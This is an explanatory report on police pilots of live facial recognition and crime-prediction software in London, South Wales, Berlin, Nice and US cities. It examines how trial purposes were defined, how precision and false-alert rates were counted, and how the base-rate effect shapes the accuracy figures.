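# What police pilots of algorithmic tools show about evaluating AI in live operations

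## The tools police have piloted and how they work

Police forces use two broad kinds of software to direct officers towards particular people or places. Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are, and officers use it to find or identify a person. Crime prediction software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who is likely to be involved. Since the early 2010s, forces in the United States and Britain have piloted both during ordinary policing, with real suspects and arrests. Los Angeles police began testing crime prediction in 2011. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, according to SW Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, and South Wales Police followed in 2017.

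Outside researchers measured or observed some of these pilots, which makes them useful to anyone testing an AI system in live operations. Like testers of newer AI systems, the researchers had to deal with rare events, staff who used their own judgement, and the question of what would have happened without the software.

### Three uses of facial recognition

Police in England and Wales use facial recognition in three ways. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, describes them in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

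Retrospective facial recognition is the oldest of these tools, and every force in England and Wales uses it. After a crime, an investigator submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera. The software compares it with stored photographs and returns a list of the most similar faces, which can look promising even when the person is not in the database. A trained operator reviews the list, and an investigating officer makes further checks on any match. The main database, the Police National Database, holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. South Wales Police ran a smaller version in 2017–18. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) describes a search of about 450,000 custody photographs that returned up to 200 ranked results.

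Officer-initiated facial recognition (officially "operator-initiated") is a phone app that officers use when they have reason to speak to someone who cannot or will not give a name. The officer photographs the person, and the app compares the photograph with a list of known people.

Live facial recognition (LFR) compares the faces of everyone passing a camera, in real time, with a list of people the police are looking for. Most of the public argument and most of the field evaluations have been about LFR.

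### One alert, from watchlist to outcome

An LFR deployment starts with the watchlist, the set of face images that the system will search for that day. The *Watchlist* guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says a senior "authorising officer" should approve the criteria for the list, which should be specific to an operation or a defined policing objective. Staff then load the images, generally custody photographs. South Wales Police usually loaded 600 to 800, and 1,200 for the 2017 Champions League final. Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, has since tested a newer system with lists of up to 180,000. List size matters because each extra image is another face that an innocent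 passer-by might resemble.

The camera sits on a van or a lamppost and covers a patch of street called the "zone of recognition", with signs to warn the public. When someone walks through the zone, the software must first detect a face in the video frame. Operators in South Wales could set the number of frames analysed per second, the number of faces analysed per frame, and the minimum number of pixels between the eyes. If a face is too small in the picture, the process stops at this step, so no alert appears and the alert log doesn't record the miss.

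If the software detects a face, it converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It compares this template with that of every watchlist image and gives each pair a similarity score. In the South Wales system, the score ran from 0 to 1. The score is not a probability, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Scores from different products also can't be compared directly. POST gives 0.6 as the threshold in some police systems, while NPL tested the Corsight software at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63.

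The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. Most passers-by score below it, and the system immediately blurs their faces and deletes their biometric data. If the threshold is 0.6 and a passer-by scores 0.64 against a photograph of someone wanted by a court, the system sends officers the two images side by side.

In the next step, adjudication, an officer judges whether the alert is credible enough to act on. In South Wales, an operator made this judgement and could send an "intervention team", usually two officers, to stop the person. Davies and colleagues concluded that "assisted" described the technology better than "automated", because the software only suggested matches and people confirmed or rejected them.

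The officers on the street then speak to the man and try to establish who he is. They may arrest him, or find that they have the wrong man. They may also find that he is the right person but has done nothing that calls for an arrest, as when police stop a registered sex offender to check that he is keeping to his conditions. The force deletes the watchlist when the operation ends.

Evaluators disagree about when in this sequence an alert counts as correct. The College of Policing's *Terminology* distinguishes a true alert, where somebody determines that the two images show the same person, from a confirmed true alert, where officers have engaged the person and established their identity. Davies and colleagues counted a true positive whenever the operator judged the match correct, so their true positives could include alerts that nobody followed up, which the College would not class as confirmed.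 Comparing two pilots therefore requires checking which definition each one used.

### What the accuracy figures count

Evaluations of LFR often use three measures, which an invented example can help distinguish. Suppose ten people who are on the watchlist and 10,000 who are not walk past a camera. The system correctly flags eight of the ten and wrongly flags four of the others, so officers receive twelve alerts.

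- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of watchlisted people passing the camera whom the system correctly flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of passers-by not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags: 4 out of 10,000, or 0.04%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: 8 out of 12, or about 67%.

The same four mistakes amount to 0.04% of the innocent people in the crowd and a third of the alerts. The 0.04% is the risk that a random passer-by is wrongly flagged, and the third is the chance that an officer who acts on an alert will stop the wrong person.

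Precision also depends on how many watchlisted people pass by. If only five had, the same software with the same TPIR and FPIR would have produced four correct alerts and four false ones, and precision would have fallen to 50%. All three measures also change with the threshold. Raising it might cut false alerts from four to one and correct alerts from eight to six. Precision would then rise to 86% while TPIR fell to 60%. A force that published only its precision would seem to have improved its system, even though the system would now miss four watchlisted people instead of two.

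In a real crowd, nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert. To measure these misses, evaluators use seeded volunteers, who agree to be put on a watchlist and walk past the camera. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* makes this the only way to calculate the "true recognition rate", its version of TPIR. The College's rate counts each pass through the zone rather than each person. The volunteers, often police staff, go on a separate "blue watchlist". The College also warns forces not to focus too closely on the true recognition rate, because raising it may produce too many false alerts.

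### From crime records to a patrol

Place-based prediction works from crime records. When a householder reports a burglary, for example, an officer records the offence, the address and the time. The time is often known only as a span of hours when the house was empty. Software then converts the address into map coordinates and assigns the burglary to a square on the map, which might be 150 metres on each side.

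Before each shift the model estimates how much crime to expect in every square on the map. The Los Angeles trial used a method from earthquake research, in which each crime temporarily raises the expected rate around it, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. In simplified form:

expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × age in days)

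Here μ is the square's long-run background rate, θ is the number of further crimes that one crime sets off on average, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. If μ is 0.02, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 (invented values), a burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 to the rate and another ten days ago adds about 0.007. The total is roughly 0.045 burglaries a day, more than double the background rate. That may be enough to put the square near the top of the ranking, although on most days no burglary will happen there.

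The department picks as many of the top squares as its patrols can cover and gives officers a map of them. Officers visit the squares between emergency calls and usually decide for themselves how long to stay and what to do. The crimes police record next go into later forecasts.

Officers have no step in this process where they can check a forecast as they would check a man's identity in the street. If the square stays quiet, the forecast may have been poor, the patrol may have deterred a burglar, or the day may have been ordinary for a square with a rate of 0.045. Evaluators cannot tell which from one square, so they have to compare many squares, or whole districts, with and without the software. Evaluation is also harder because the model forecasts recorded crime, and for some offences, such as drug possession, the record depends heavily on where officers look.

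Person-based prediction applies similar reasoning to individuals. Chicago police piloted the Strategic Subject List in 2013. It identified people at high estimated risk of involvement in gun violence, based partly on who had been arrested with them. The right police response is much less obvious for a person on such a list than for a square on a map.

### Pilots, laboratory tests and routine use

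A laboratory test measures the software alone, so no officer decides whether an alert is correct and nobody gets stopped. NPL (2026) tested the Corsight system for British police this way, in what the testing standards call a "technology evaluation", reusing a 2022 dataset collected to test a different company's algorithm. With recorded data, testers can rerun the same faces at any threshold and against any watchlist.

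In a pilot, a police force uses the software in real operations for a limited time or in a limited place, to learn about it before deciding on wider use. This exposes the software to crowds, bad light, tired staff and competing calls. It also has consequences for the public, because any arrests during a pilot are real. Some designs combine a controlled test with live operations. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans during active deployments in Essex.

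Unlike a pilot, routine use has no end date and no pending decision. The two can be hard to tell apart on the street, because the van and the officers look the same, and a force can keep calling something a pilot long after it has stopped trying to learn from it. A deployment deserves to be called a pilot only if it could answer a question and somebody is collecting the data to answer it.

Three more terms help explain how a pilot can lead to a wrong conclusion. External validity is how far a trial's result holds in other places, times, populations and software versions. An operator selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people running a tool choose the sites, targets, staff or alerts that the trial observes. Fidelity is how closely the people in a trial followed its design.

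The table below lists the main pilots. RAND is an American policy research institute. The Croydon pilot used fixed cameras instead of vans, and the Metropolitan Police, which ran it, reported the results itself in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

| Place | Years | Tool | Evaluator | Kind of design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 2011–13 | Place-based prediction | Academics, some of them founders of the software's vendor | Random assignment of days to the software's map or an analyst's |
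| Shreveport, Louisiana | 2012 | Place-based prediction | RAND | Random assignment of police districts |
| Chicago | 2013 | Person-based prediction | RAND | Comparison with similar people off the list, without random assignment |
| Philadelphia | 2015–16 | Place-based prediction | Temple University | Random assignment of districts to different kinds of patrol |
| London | 2016–19 | LFR | The Met with NPL; separately, University of Essex researchers | Live deployments with seeded volunteers; observation of officers at work |
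| South Wales | 2017–18 | LFR and retrospective | Cardiff University | Observation, operators' logs and a small field trial |
| Essex | Published 2026 | LFR | University of Cambridge; separately, NPL | Actors walking past live cameras; laboratory test on recorded data |
| Croydon, London | 2025–26 | LFR on fixed cameras | The Met | Force's own counts, and crime compared with a year earlier |
| London | 2026 | Officer-initiated | The Met | Six-month proof of concept |

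### The present scale of use in Britain

British forces have moved beyond pilots with LFR, and the Met has used it operationally since 2020. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales as users in March 2026. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* for November 2025 also lists 13 by name. Statewatch's *England*, a mid-2026 article from a civil liberties organisation, adds Cambridgeshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley, so the total is now at least 16.

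The number of scans has grown faster than the number of forces using live facial recognition. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* reports that police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and that van deployments rose from 63 to at least 256. In 2025 the Met alone scanned more than 3.5 million faces.

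Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reported in January 2026 that the government would raise the number of LFR vans available to police from 10 to 50. Later official statements instead refer to a threefold increase. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) describes 40 more units as "tripling current capacity", and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) refers to £11 million to triple the number of vans. Adding 40 units triples the total only if police already had about 20, rather than 10, so the later starting figure presumably includes vans that forces had bought themselves.

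The Met is also moving beyond van-mounted cameras. After Croydon, it planned to put temporary fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a separate LFR trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000.

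The newest pilot is the Metropolitan Police's trial of its own version of the facial recognition phone app that South Wales and Gwent police already use. The Met describes the trial as a six-month proof of concept for a small number of trained users in frontline and custody roles, intended to evaluate the app before the force considers wider deployment. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), a group that campaigns against police facial recognition, 100 officers were trying the app on London's streets by 20 November 2026.

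## Stating what the trial is meant to show

A police force testing facial recognition first has to choose what it wants to learn. It may want to know how well the software matches faces on a real street (functional performance), or whether the software, officers and procedures together help police find and arrest wanted people (operational effectiveness). Software can match faces very well and still be of little use if, for instance, officers often lose people in the crowd before reaching them.

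Yeung and Li's *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (2025) compares trials of live facial recognition in Berlin, Nice, London and South Wales. Police in Berlin and Nice used the systems to look for volunteers, while police in London and South Wales used them to look for real suspects. Police can count misses in a trial with volunteers, but they can't find out whether alerts lead to lawful arrests, because nobody gets arrested.

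The legal scholars Yeung and Li want field trials to be ethically, legally and epistemically responsible. By "epistemically responsible" they mean designed so that people can learn something reliable from the trial. Before the trial starts, the organisers should write down its purpose, the data that will serve as evidence, and the criteria for success. They should also say whether they are testing functional performance, operational effectiveness or both.

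Stating the purpose in advance matters because one LFR deployment produces many numbers, including faces scanned, alerts, stops and arrests. A force that chooses its measure of success afterwards can nearly always find one on which it did well. The purpose also determines the design. A force needs volunteers to learn how often the system misses people, and a crew working as it normally would to learn how many officers a deployment occupies.

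A weakness of the comparison is that Yeung and Li relied on public sources in English and, where they found no document stating a trial's purpose, inferred it from how police ran the trial. For Berlin, the German government's written answers to members of parliament fill some of the gaps.

### Berlin: a matching test with a policing goal

From August 2017 to July 2018, Germany's Federal Police tested three vendors' systems at Berlin Südkreuz, a railway station that about 106,000 people pass through each day. The force rented the software and ran it on the station's existing cameras. In the first six months, it loaded the software with good-quality photographs of 312 volunteers who regularly used the station.

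The second phase, with 201 volunteers, used several stills of each person from the station's cameras to find out whether the systems could cope with the poorer pictures that police often have of wanted people. Yeung and Li describe this phase as a test of software that spots suspicious behaviour, but that was a separate project planned for 2019, according to the federal government's answer to parliament, *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018).

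Each volunteer carried a transmitter, and a receiver logged the time whenever one walked through the recognition zone. This gave police a record of every pass, independent of the cameras. If the log showed a volunteer in the zone at 8.14 and no alert followed, the system had missed her. Volunteers received a 25-euro voucher, and some of those who walked through most often won an Apple Watch. Markings showed other passengers how to avoid the zone. Police checked the data by hand, usually for at least seven days in each month.

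This was a good way to measure functional performance, but the government had defined success differently. Shortly before the trial began, members of parliament asked what recognition rate would count as a success. Two weeks into the trial, the federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten* (2017) that success did not depend on any particular rate. The trial would succeed if it established "significant added value" for the Federal Police's work. The reply did not specify how to measure added value or how much would be significant.

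In an interview with FIfF (2018), an association of German computer professionals, Ulrich Schellenberg of the German Bar Association said he suspected that officials meant to present the project as a success whatever the numbers were. He had some grounds for suspicion. The Bundesregierung's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz*, another of the parliamentary papers, cites a news report from December 2017, when the trial still had seven months to run, that the interior minister was already planning nationwide facial recognition.

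The Federal Police published its results in October 2018. The hit rate below is roughly TPIR, and the false hit rate is roughly FPIR.

| Phase and setting | Hit rate | False hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase one, results of all three systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% |
| Phase one, average of the single systems | 68.5% | not given |
| Phase two, alert if any one system finds a match | over 80% | 0.34% |
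| Phase two, alert only if all three systems agree | about two thirds | 0.00018% |

The Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, accused the police of deliberately embellishing the results. Left party members of parliament objected that the 76.7% depended on running three products at once. They also doubted the better figures from phase two, because the systems only had to recognise people in pictures from the same cameras. The German government replied that other stations have similar cameras, so the pictures could just as well have come from there. That may be right, but the trial did not test it.

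Even the basic accuracy figure is in dispute. According to Yeung and Li, the interior ministry announced 80% accuracy when the success rate actually ranged from 12% to 65.8%. The single systems can't have averaged 68.5% if none of them exceeded 65.8%, so these figures must be based on different measures. If the ministry had named one measure in advance, the dispute would at least have been about the same measure.

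Without a stated limit on false alerts, nobody can say which of the two settings in the bottom rows of the table did better. The test cameras captured about 26,000 people a day, so a false hit rate of 0.34% means about 88 false alerts a day. Requiring all three systems to agree reduces that to about one every three weeks, but it also lowers the hit rate from over 80% to about two thirds. Police might well accept 88 false alerts a day during a hunt for a terrorist, but they might not for routine use.

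The trial also left out officers' checks of the alerts, which would have connected accuracy to added value. The government argued that an officer could quickly dismiss a false alert by comparing the two pictures, but when members of parliament asked how officers had done this, it replied that the trial had not included it. So the trial did not show how long the checks take or how often officers get them wrong. The Federal Police still judged two of the three systems suitable for practical police use.

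In January 2020 the interior ministry decided not to install facial recognition at stations and airports for the time being and to add ordinary cameras instead. Six years later the Federal Police was still running its station cameras without AI. The Bundesregierung's *Rechtsgrundlagen, Einsatzpraxis und Kontrollmechanismen polizeilicher Überwachungstechnologien* (2026) adds that live use would first need a specific law that complies with the EU's AI Act.

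### Nice: a success with eight volunteers

The Nice trial was far smaller. It lasted three days in February 2019, at one entrance to the city's carnival, where six cameras covered four security gates. A company from Monaco supplied the software for free. The city's report gave the purpose as testing the "relevance of such a tool" for citizens' well-being and safety, which is so vague that hardly any result could count against it. Volunteers acted out situations such as police finding a lost child or picking out a wanted person.

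Yeung and Li report that only eight volunteers supplied photographs for the watchlist. One wore a disguise and another handed in a 40-year-old picture. The city declared the trial a success and later announced plans for tests lasting six months to a year.

Eight people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Suppose each walked past once and the system found them all. A system that finds only 70% of people would get the same result about one time in seventeen (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058), so even a perfect score would leave a real possibility that the software misses three people in ten. It was sensible to test a disguise and an old photograph, but one case of each can't show how often the software succeeds with them.

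### London and South Wales: policing goals without a plan to test them

The Met ran ten operational deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, and South Wales Police ran 69 between 2017 and 2020. Both forces used watchlists of people who were actually wanted, and officers stopped and arrested some of them. These deployments could have taught police a good deal about how well the technology works in operations. However, Yeung and Li found no stated purpose for the South Wales deployments more specific than testing "overall utility". The force also hoped to learn whether the technology prevents crime, but its evaluators at Cardiff University could not quantify any effect.

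The London trials are better documented, because two University of Essex researchers watched the last six deployments and read the Met's planning papers. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, quote an evaluation plan whose stated objective was to understand LFR's "potential as a tool for operational policing". Under the plan, the Met would determine how well LFR would perform, what influenced that performance, and which useful functions the product lacked. These questions are mostly about the technology, and Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for judging whether LFR was useful to the police.

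Other Met papers did set policing aims, such as disrupting crime and reassuring the public, but did not explain how to evaluate them. The Met does not appear to have measured reassurance. At the first deployment the researchers observed, in Stratford, east London, briefings justified LFR as a way to detect wanted people and to deter, displace and disrupt crime.

Each of those effects needs different evidence. Detection produces arrests near the van, deterrence produces fewer offences and perhaps no arrests, and displacement produces more offences somewhere else. A day without alerts could therefore count as a failure to detect anyone or as a success for deterrence. In a similar case, Yeung and Li note that some officers took people avoiding the cameras as a sign that LFR was disrupting crime.

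The Met also changed its methods as it went along. Its watchlists ranged from 42 to 2,401 people, and the criteria for inclusion changed too. Such changes are reasonable while a force is still working out how to run a deployment, and Fussey and Murray accept that a trial may include open-ended questions. But the ten deployments did not all test the same method, so their combined results provide little evidence about any one way of using LFR.

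NPL's official evaluation for the Met concluded in 2020 that LFR would help the force stop dangerous offenders and make London safer. Yeung and Li call this conclusion "methodologically indefensible", and they seem right, since nobody had defined success in advance and the evaluation gave no concrete evidence about safety. They note that the Met announced permanent use in January 2020 without referring to the trial's findings. They also suggest that the Met used the word "trial" merely to calm the public. That is harder to establish, because a force that sincerely wanted to learn but had no research plan would have left much the same record.

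### Whether to test in live operations at all

The police argue that only real operations test every step from the alert to the arrest, and this is a serious argument for operational trials. In April 2019 the Met ran one extra trial in which everyone on the watchlist was a volunteer. Members of its evaluation team told Fussey and Murray that they had learned little about policing from it because the setting was too artificial.

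The researchers' observations partly support the police. In four of the 26 cases where officers tried to stop someone after an alert, they lost the person in the crowd. Some people turned out to be on the watchlist for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. A matching test with volunteers would not have revealed either problem.

The main objection is that a trial run inside a police operation is hard to distinguish from the operation. When a man turns round to avoid the camera, a researcher should record that he has declined to take part, but an officer may see a reason to stop him. An officer who expects a longer watchlist to lead to more arrests also has good reason to lengthen it halfway through the trial, but a researcher needs it to stay the same.

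Paul Wiles, then the government's Biometrics Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that he and the police did not always mean the same thing by "trial". The police tended to mean something they try before using it operationally, whereas he meant a process that ends in a decision based on the evidence. He added that the Met's methods had improved over time.

Operational trials may also fail to test a tool the way police will later use it. In London and South Wales, a large team of officers waited near the cameras, which isn't how forces normally staff a street. Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, told Fussey and Murray that police could never routinely station 20 officers around a van. An arrest rate from such a deployment might not hold with only six officers.

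The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory body, took a position between the two sides. It argued in 2018 that the Met could have measured the software's errors in a simulation with consenting volunteers, and that testing on the public would have been easier to justify once the force had learned all it could that way. This resembles the sequence of drug trials, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter has proposed for algorithms. In his scheme, as Yeung and Li present it, evaluators first measure accuracy on stored data, then compare the algorithm with human experts, and only then test whether using it does more good than harm. He found very few evaluations of medical or policing algorithms that had reached the last stage.

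The panel's order seems better. If the software misses most of the volunteers, the force doesn't need to stop members of the public to learn that the software doesn't work. If it finds most of them, the force can concentrate its live trial on what the officers do.

A live trial can also include volunteers. Fussey and Murray note that each London deployment they observed included a few for the technical evaluation, so Yeung and Li's claim that the trials could not count misses is true only of the real suspects. If officers respond to alerts for volunteers as they would to any other, the volunteers can also test the steps after the alert.

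### A trial question on one page

The example below applies this idea to an invented force deciding whether to buy an LFR van. The volunteers' photographs go onto the force's usual watchlist. Officers know that some alerts will be for volunteers, but not which ones.

| Item | What the force writes down before the first deployment |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | On a busy Saturday, one van with a crew of six officers can find and stop most of the people on its watchlist who walk past, and will rarely stop anyone else. |
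| Population | 200 adult volunteers, similar in age, sex and ethnicity to the people on the force's usual watchlists, with photographs taken in a custody suite. Each walks down the high street once, at a random time, during one of ten deployments. The other passers-by, about 60,000 people, also count. |
| Measure | The share of volunteers whom officers stop and correctly identify within five minutes, and the number of other people whom officers stop because of a false alert. |
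| Success level | Officers stop at least 140 of the 200 volunteers (70%) and no more than 6 other people by mistake. |
| Failure level | Officers stop fewer than 100 volunteers (50%), or more than 18 other people by mistake. |

The claim covers only events up to the stop. To claim that the van also reduces crime, the force would need a second page with a different measure, and probably a much larger trial.

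The gap between 50% and 70% allows for luck. With 200 volunteers, chance alone can easily move the result six or seven percentage points either way, so a crew that really finds only half of them is very unlikely to reach 140. The levels depend on a judgement about what would make the van worth its cost and its mistakes. That judgement can't be derived from trial data, so a senior officer has to make it and sign the page before the first deployment.

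The result may also fall between the two levels. If officers stop 120 volunteers, the force has no reason to buy the van or to give up on it. The force should write on the page in advance what it will do in that case, for example repeat the trial once with new volunteers and not buy the van in the meantime.

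## Measuring accuracy in a live crowd

Even a force that has chosen its question carefully can report the answer in ways that seem contradictory. In 2019 the press reported that the Met's facial recognition system was wrong in 81% of cases. The Met preferred to divide its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1% for the same six deployments, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

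Both sides calculated their figures correctly, but the 81% is a share of alerts and the 0.1% is a share of faces. The figures are so far apart because the cameras scanned hundreds of faces for every alert. The 81% also includes alerts that nobody checked, so it isn't quite the share of alerts that were wrong.

### What became of 42 alerts in London

Fussey and Murray recorded 46 alerts at the six deployments they watched. They left out three that came before the street teams were in place, because nobody could have acted on them, and one because the system had flagged the same person twice in an afternoon in Romford. The other 42 ended as follows.

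| Outcome | Alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Officers rejected the alert as not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but failed, usually because they lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and found that the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and found that the match was right | 8 |

Of the 42 alerts, officers pursued 26 and completed 22 stops. Eight of the people they stopped were the right person, which is 36% of stops and 19% of all alerts. The 81% reported in headlines is the remaining share of alerts, so it counts every unchecked alert as wrong. Using the 36% figure leaves out the unchecked alerts, which is reasonable only if they would have turned out right about as often as the checked ones.

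Nobody knows how many of the 20 unchecked alerts were correct, so the true precision could be anywhere from 19% to 67%. The lower figure assumes that all 20 were wrong, which leaves eight correct alerts out of 42. The higher figure assumes that all 20 were right, which brings the total to 28 out of 42.

The top of that range is hard to believe, because officers would have to have been wrong about all 16 alerts they rejected. Some rejections are easy, for example when the two pictures show people of obviously different ages. But officers stopped people after 22 alerts and 14 of those alerts were wrong, so they may also have rejected a few correct ones. If every rejection was right, and the four people who got away were like the 22 whom officers stopped, precision would be about 23%. That is probably close to the truth, but unlike the range of 19% to 67%, it depends on those assumptions.

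Fussey and Murray also applied the South Wales definition, which relies on the operator's judgement. 16 of the 42 alerts (38%) were false by that definition. The same deployments could therefore be reported as having an error rate of 0.1%, 38%, 64% (14 of the 22 stops) or 81%.

According to Yeung and Li's summary of the official report on the London trials, which the Met and NPL published in 2020, officers engaged people after alerts 27 times across all ten deployments and confirmed ten of the matches as correct. That is 37%, almost the same as Fussey and Murray's 36%. The Met and its critics mostly disagreed about which denominator to use.

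The number of faces is also less certain than it looks. Yeung and Li give about 18,260 for all ten deployments. Fussey and Murray list 150 alerts for the same ten, 96 of them at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, when the Met was still using an older algorithm. If most of the unconfirmed alerts were false, the error rate per face would be closer to 0.8% than to 0.1%. The face count may cover only the later deployments. A force that publishes a rate per face should say which deployments it covers and whether someone who walks past three times counts as one face or three.

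### How the crowd changes precision

Even when the false alert rate is low, precision can fall sharply if few wanted people pass by. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the Met's software in an operational environment. At a threshold of 0.6, the true positive identification rate was 89% and the false positive identification rate was 0.017%, or roughly one false alert per 6,000 people, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*.

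Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera running this software, and 50 of them are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags 89% of the 50, or about 44.5 people on average. It also wrongly flags 0.017% of the other 99,950, or about 17. Precision is then 44.5 out of 61.5, or 72%. In general:

precision = (W × TPIR) ÷ (W × TPIR + N × FPIR)

W is the number of people on the watchlist who walk past, and N is the number of other people who do. The table shows what happens when W changes and the crowd stays at 100,000.

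| Watchlisted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 445 | 17 | 96% |
| 50 | 44.5 | 17 | 72% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 17 | 21% |
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 0% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly everyone in the crowd is off the watchlist in every row. The number of correct alerts falls in proportion to W. When about 19 watchlisted people are in the crowd, an alert is as likely to be wrong as right. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. Because of it, a force can't promise a level of precision without some idea of how many watchlisted people will turn up.

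In a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. Precision was therefore 12.5%, while the error rate per face (FPIR) was 0.08%. Big Brother Watch uses the case to argue that the per-face rate lets the Met overstate its accuracy, since it doesn't reflect how many alerts were right. That is a fair criticism of FPIR as a headline figure, but FPIR is still the better measure for comparing software because it doesn't depend on how many wanted people were in the crowd.

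By June 2026, the British Transport Police's pilot at London railway stations had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, as Big Brother Watch's *Metro* (2026) reports. False alerts therefore made up about 0.0003% of scans and 100% of alerts. The campaigners called the figures "laughable", but the counts alone can't show whether the software failed. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past, or several people did and the system missed them all.

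Recent false alert rates are also far lower than NPL's test suggests. The Met reported ten false alerts in more than three million scans in its 2025 annual figures, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. An FPIR of 0.017% would have produced about 500. Newer software, a higher threshold, shorter lists or a narrower definition of a false alert could each explain part of the gap.

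The base-rate arithmetic also helps with a recurring argument from the London trials, where some planners wanted longer watchlists because they expected more matches. The 2020 report partly supports them, citing the longer lists as a key reason why eight of the nine arrests came in the last few deployments. But Fussey and Murray found no consistent relationship between list length and the number of alerts. The same list of 2,226 people produced five alerts in Soho on one day and nine the next.

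Longer lists may well have helped, but W counts only the listed people who walk past. Adding a thousand people who never visit Soho to the list can produce more false alerts there but no more correct ones. The Met also brought in better cameras between Soho and Romford, so the later arrests can't all be attributed to the lists.

### South Wales before and after a new algorithm

Partway through the Cardiff University evaluation, in October 2017, the Japanese vendor NEC replaced the S17 algorithm that South Wales Police had been using with a newer one called M20. Davies and colleagues had complete data for 11 deployments, totaling about 55 hours. They took the outcomes from operators' logbooks, so "correct" and "false" below refer to the operator's decision.

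| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 2,710 | 146 |
| Judged correct | 94 (3%) | 38 (26%) |
| Judged false | 1,962 (72%) | 72 (49%) |
| Outcome unknown | 654 (24%) | 36 (25%) |
| Arrests | 4 | 14 |

About a quarter of the outcomes are missing in each column, so the method used for London applies here too. Precision was between 3% and 28% under the old algorithm and between 26% and 51% under the new one, depending on how many of the unknown alerts were correct. The ranges barely overlap, so precision improved, at least as the operators judged it, unless nearly all the old unknowns were correct and nearly all the new ones were false.

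Davies and colleagues report that the share of correct alerts rose from 3% at the Champions League final in June 2017 to 46% at the Six Nations rugby matches. They credit both the new software and operators' growing familiarity with the settings, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. The final had a longer watchlist than later events, and the force was improving the way it took custody photographs. A bigger crowd with the same number of wanted people would also lower the share of correct alerts, even if the software stayed the same.

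A fairer comparison would run both algorithms on the same video with the same watchlist. The evaluation's count of deployments implies that the force ran both versions at one event, but the published totals don't show that event's results separately.

The evaluation's summary also gives a total of 2,755 false positives, although the table contains only 2,034 alerts that operators judged false. Counting the 690 unknown outcomes as false explains most of the difference. Someone who quotes the 2,755 is therefore using a broader definition of a false positive than someone who adds up the table.

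According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*, incorrect alerts in South Wales have since fallen steeply. This benefits passers-by, but it doesn't show whether the system finds more of the people police are looking for.

### Counting the people the system misses

Yeung and Li argue that the London and South Wales trials could not measure the software's matching accuracy at all, because the police can't count the real suspects the system misses.

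But at each deployment the Met also used a "blue list" of police officers, technical staff and others involved in the trials to monitor the system's performance. In January 2020 police said the cameras could identify 70% of suspects, as DIGIT reported. Nobody could have calculated that rate for suspects, so the 70% presumably describes the people on the blue list. If so, the London trials measured matching accuracy only for people involved in the trials.

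A colleague is probably easier to recognise than a suspect. She is likely to have supplied a recent photograph, while a suspect's custody photograph may be ten years old, and she has no reason to hide her face. The 70% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for wanted people.

Even an imperfect rate allows a rough estimate of how many listed people the system missed. Officers in London confirmed eight correct alerts at the six observed deployments. If the system flags 70% of listed people, about 11 walked past and it missed about three of them. Any correct alerts among the 20 that nobody checked would raise both estimates.

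A usable rate also requires a reliable record of each time a volunteer passes a camera, and trials tend to fail at this. The Berlin trial used transmitters to record passes. South Wales Police used a "blue list" of its own staff, but its records became so unreliable after the Champions League final that Davies and colleagues removed blue-list matches from their analysis. The force therefore got no usable miss rate from months of having volunteers in front of its cameras.

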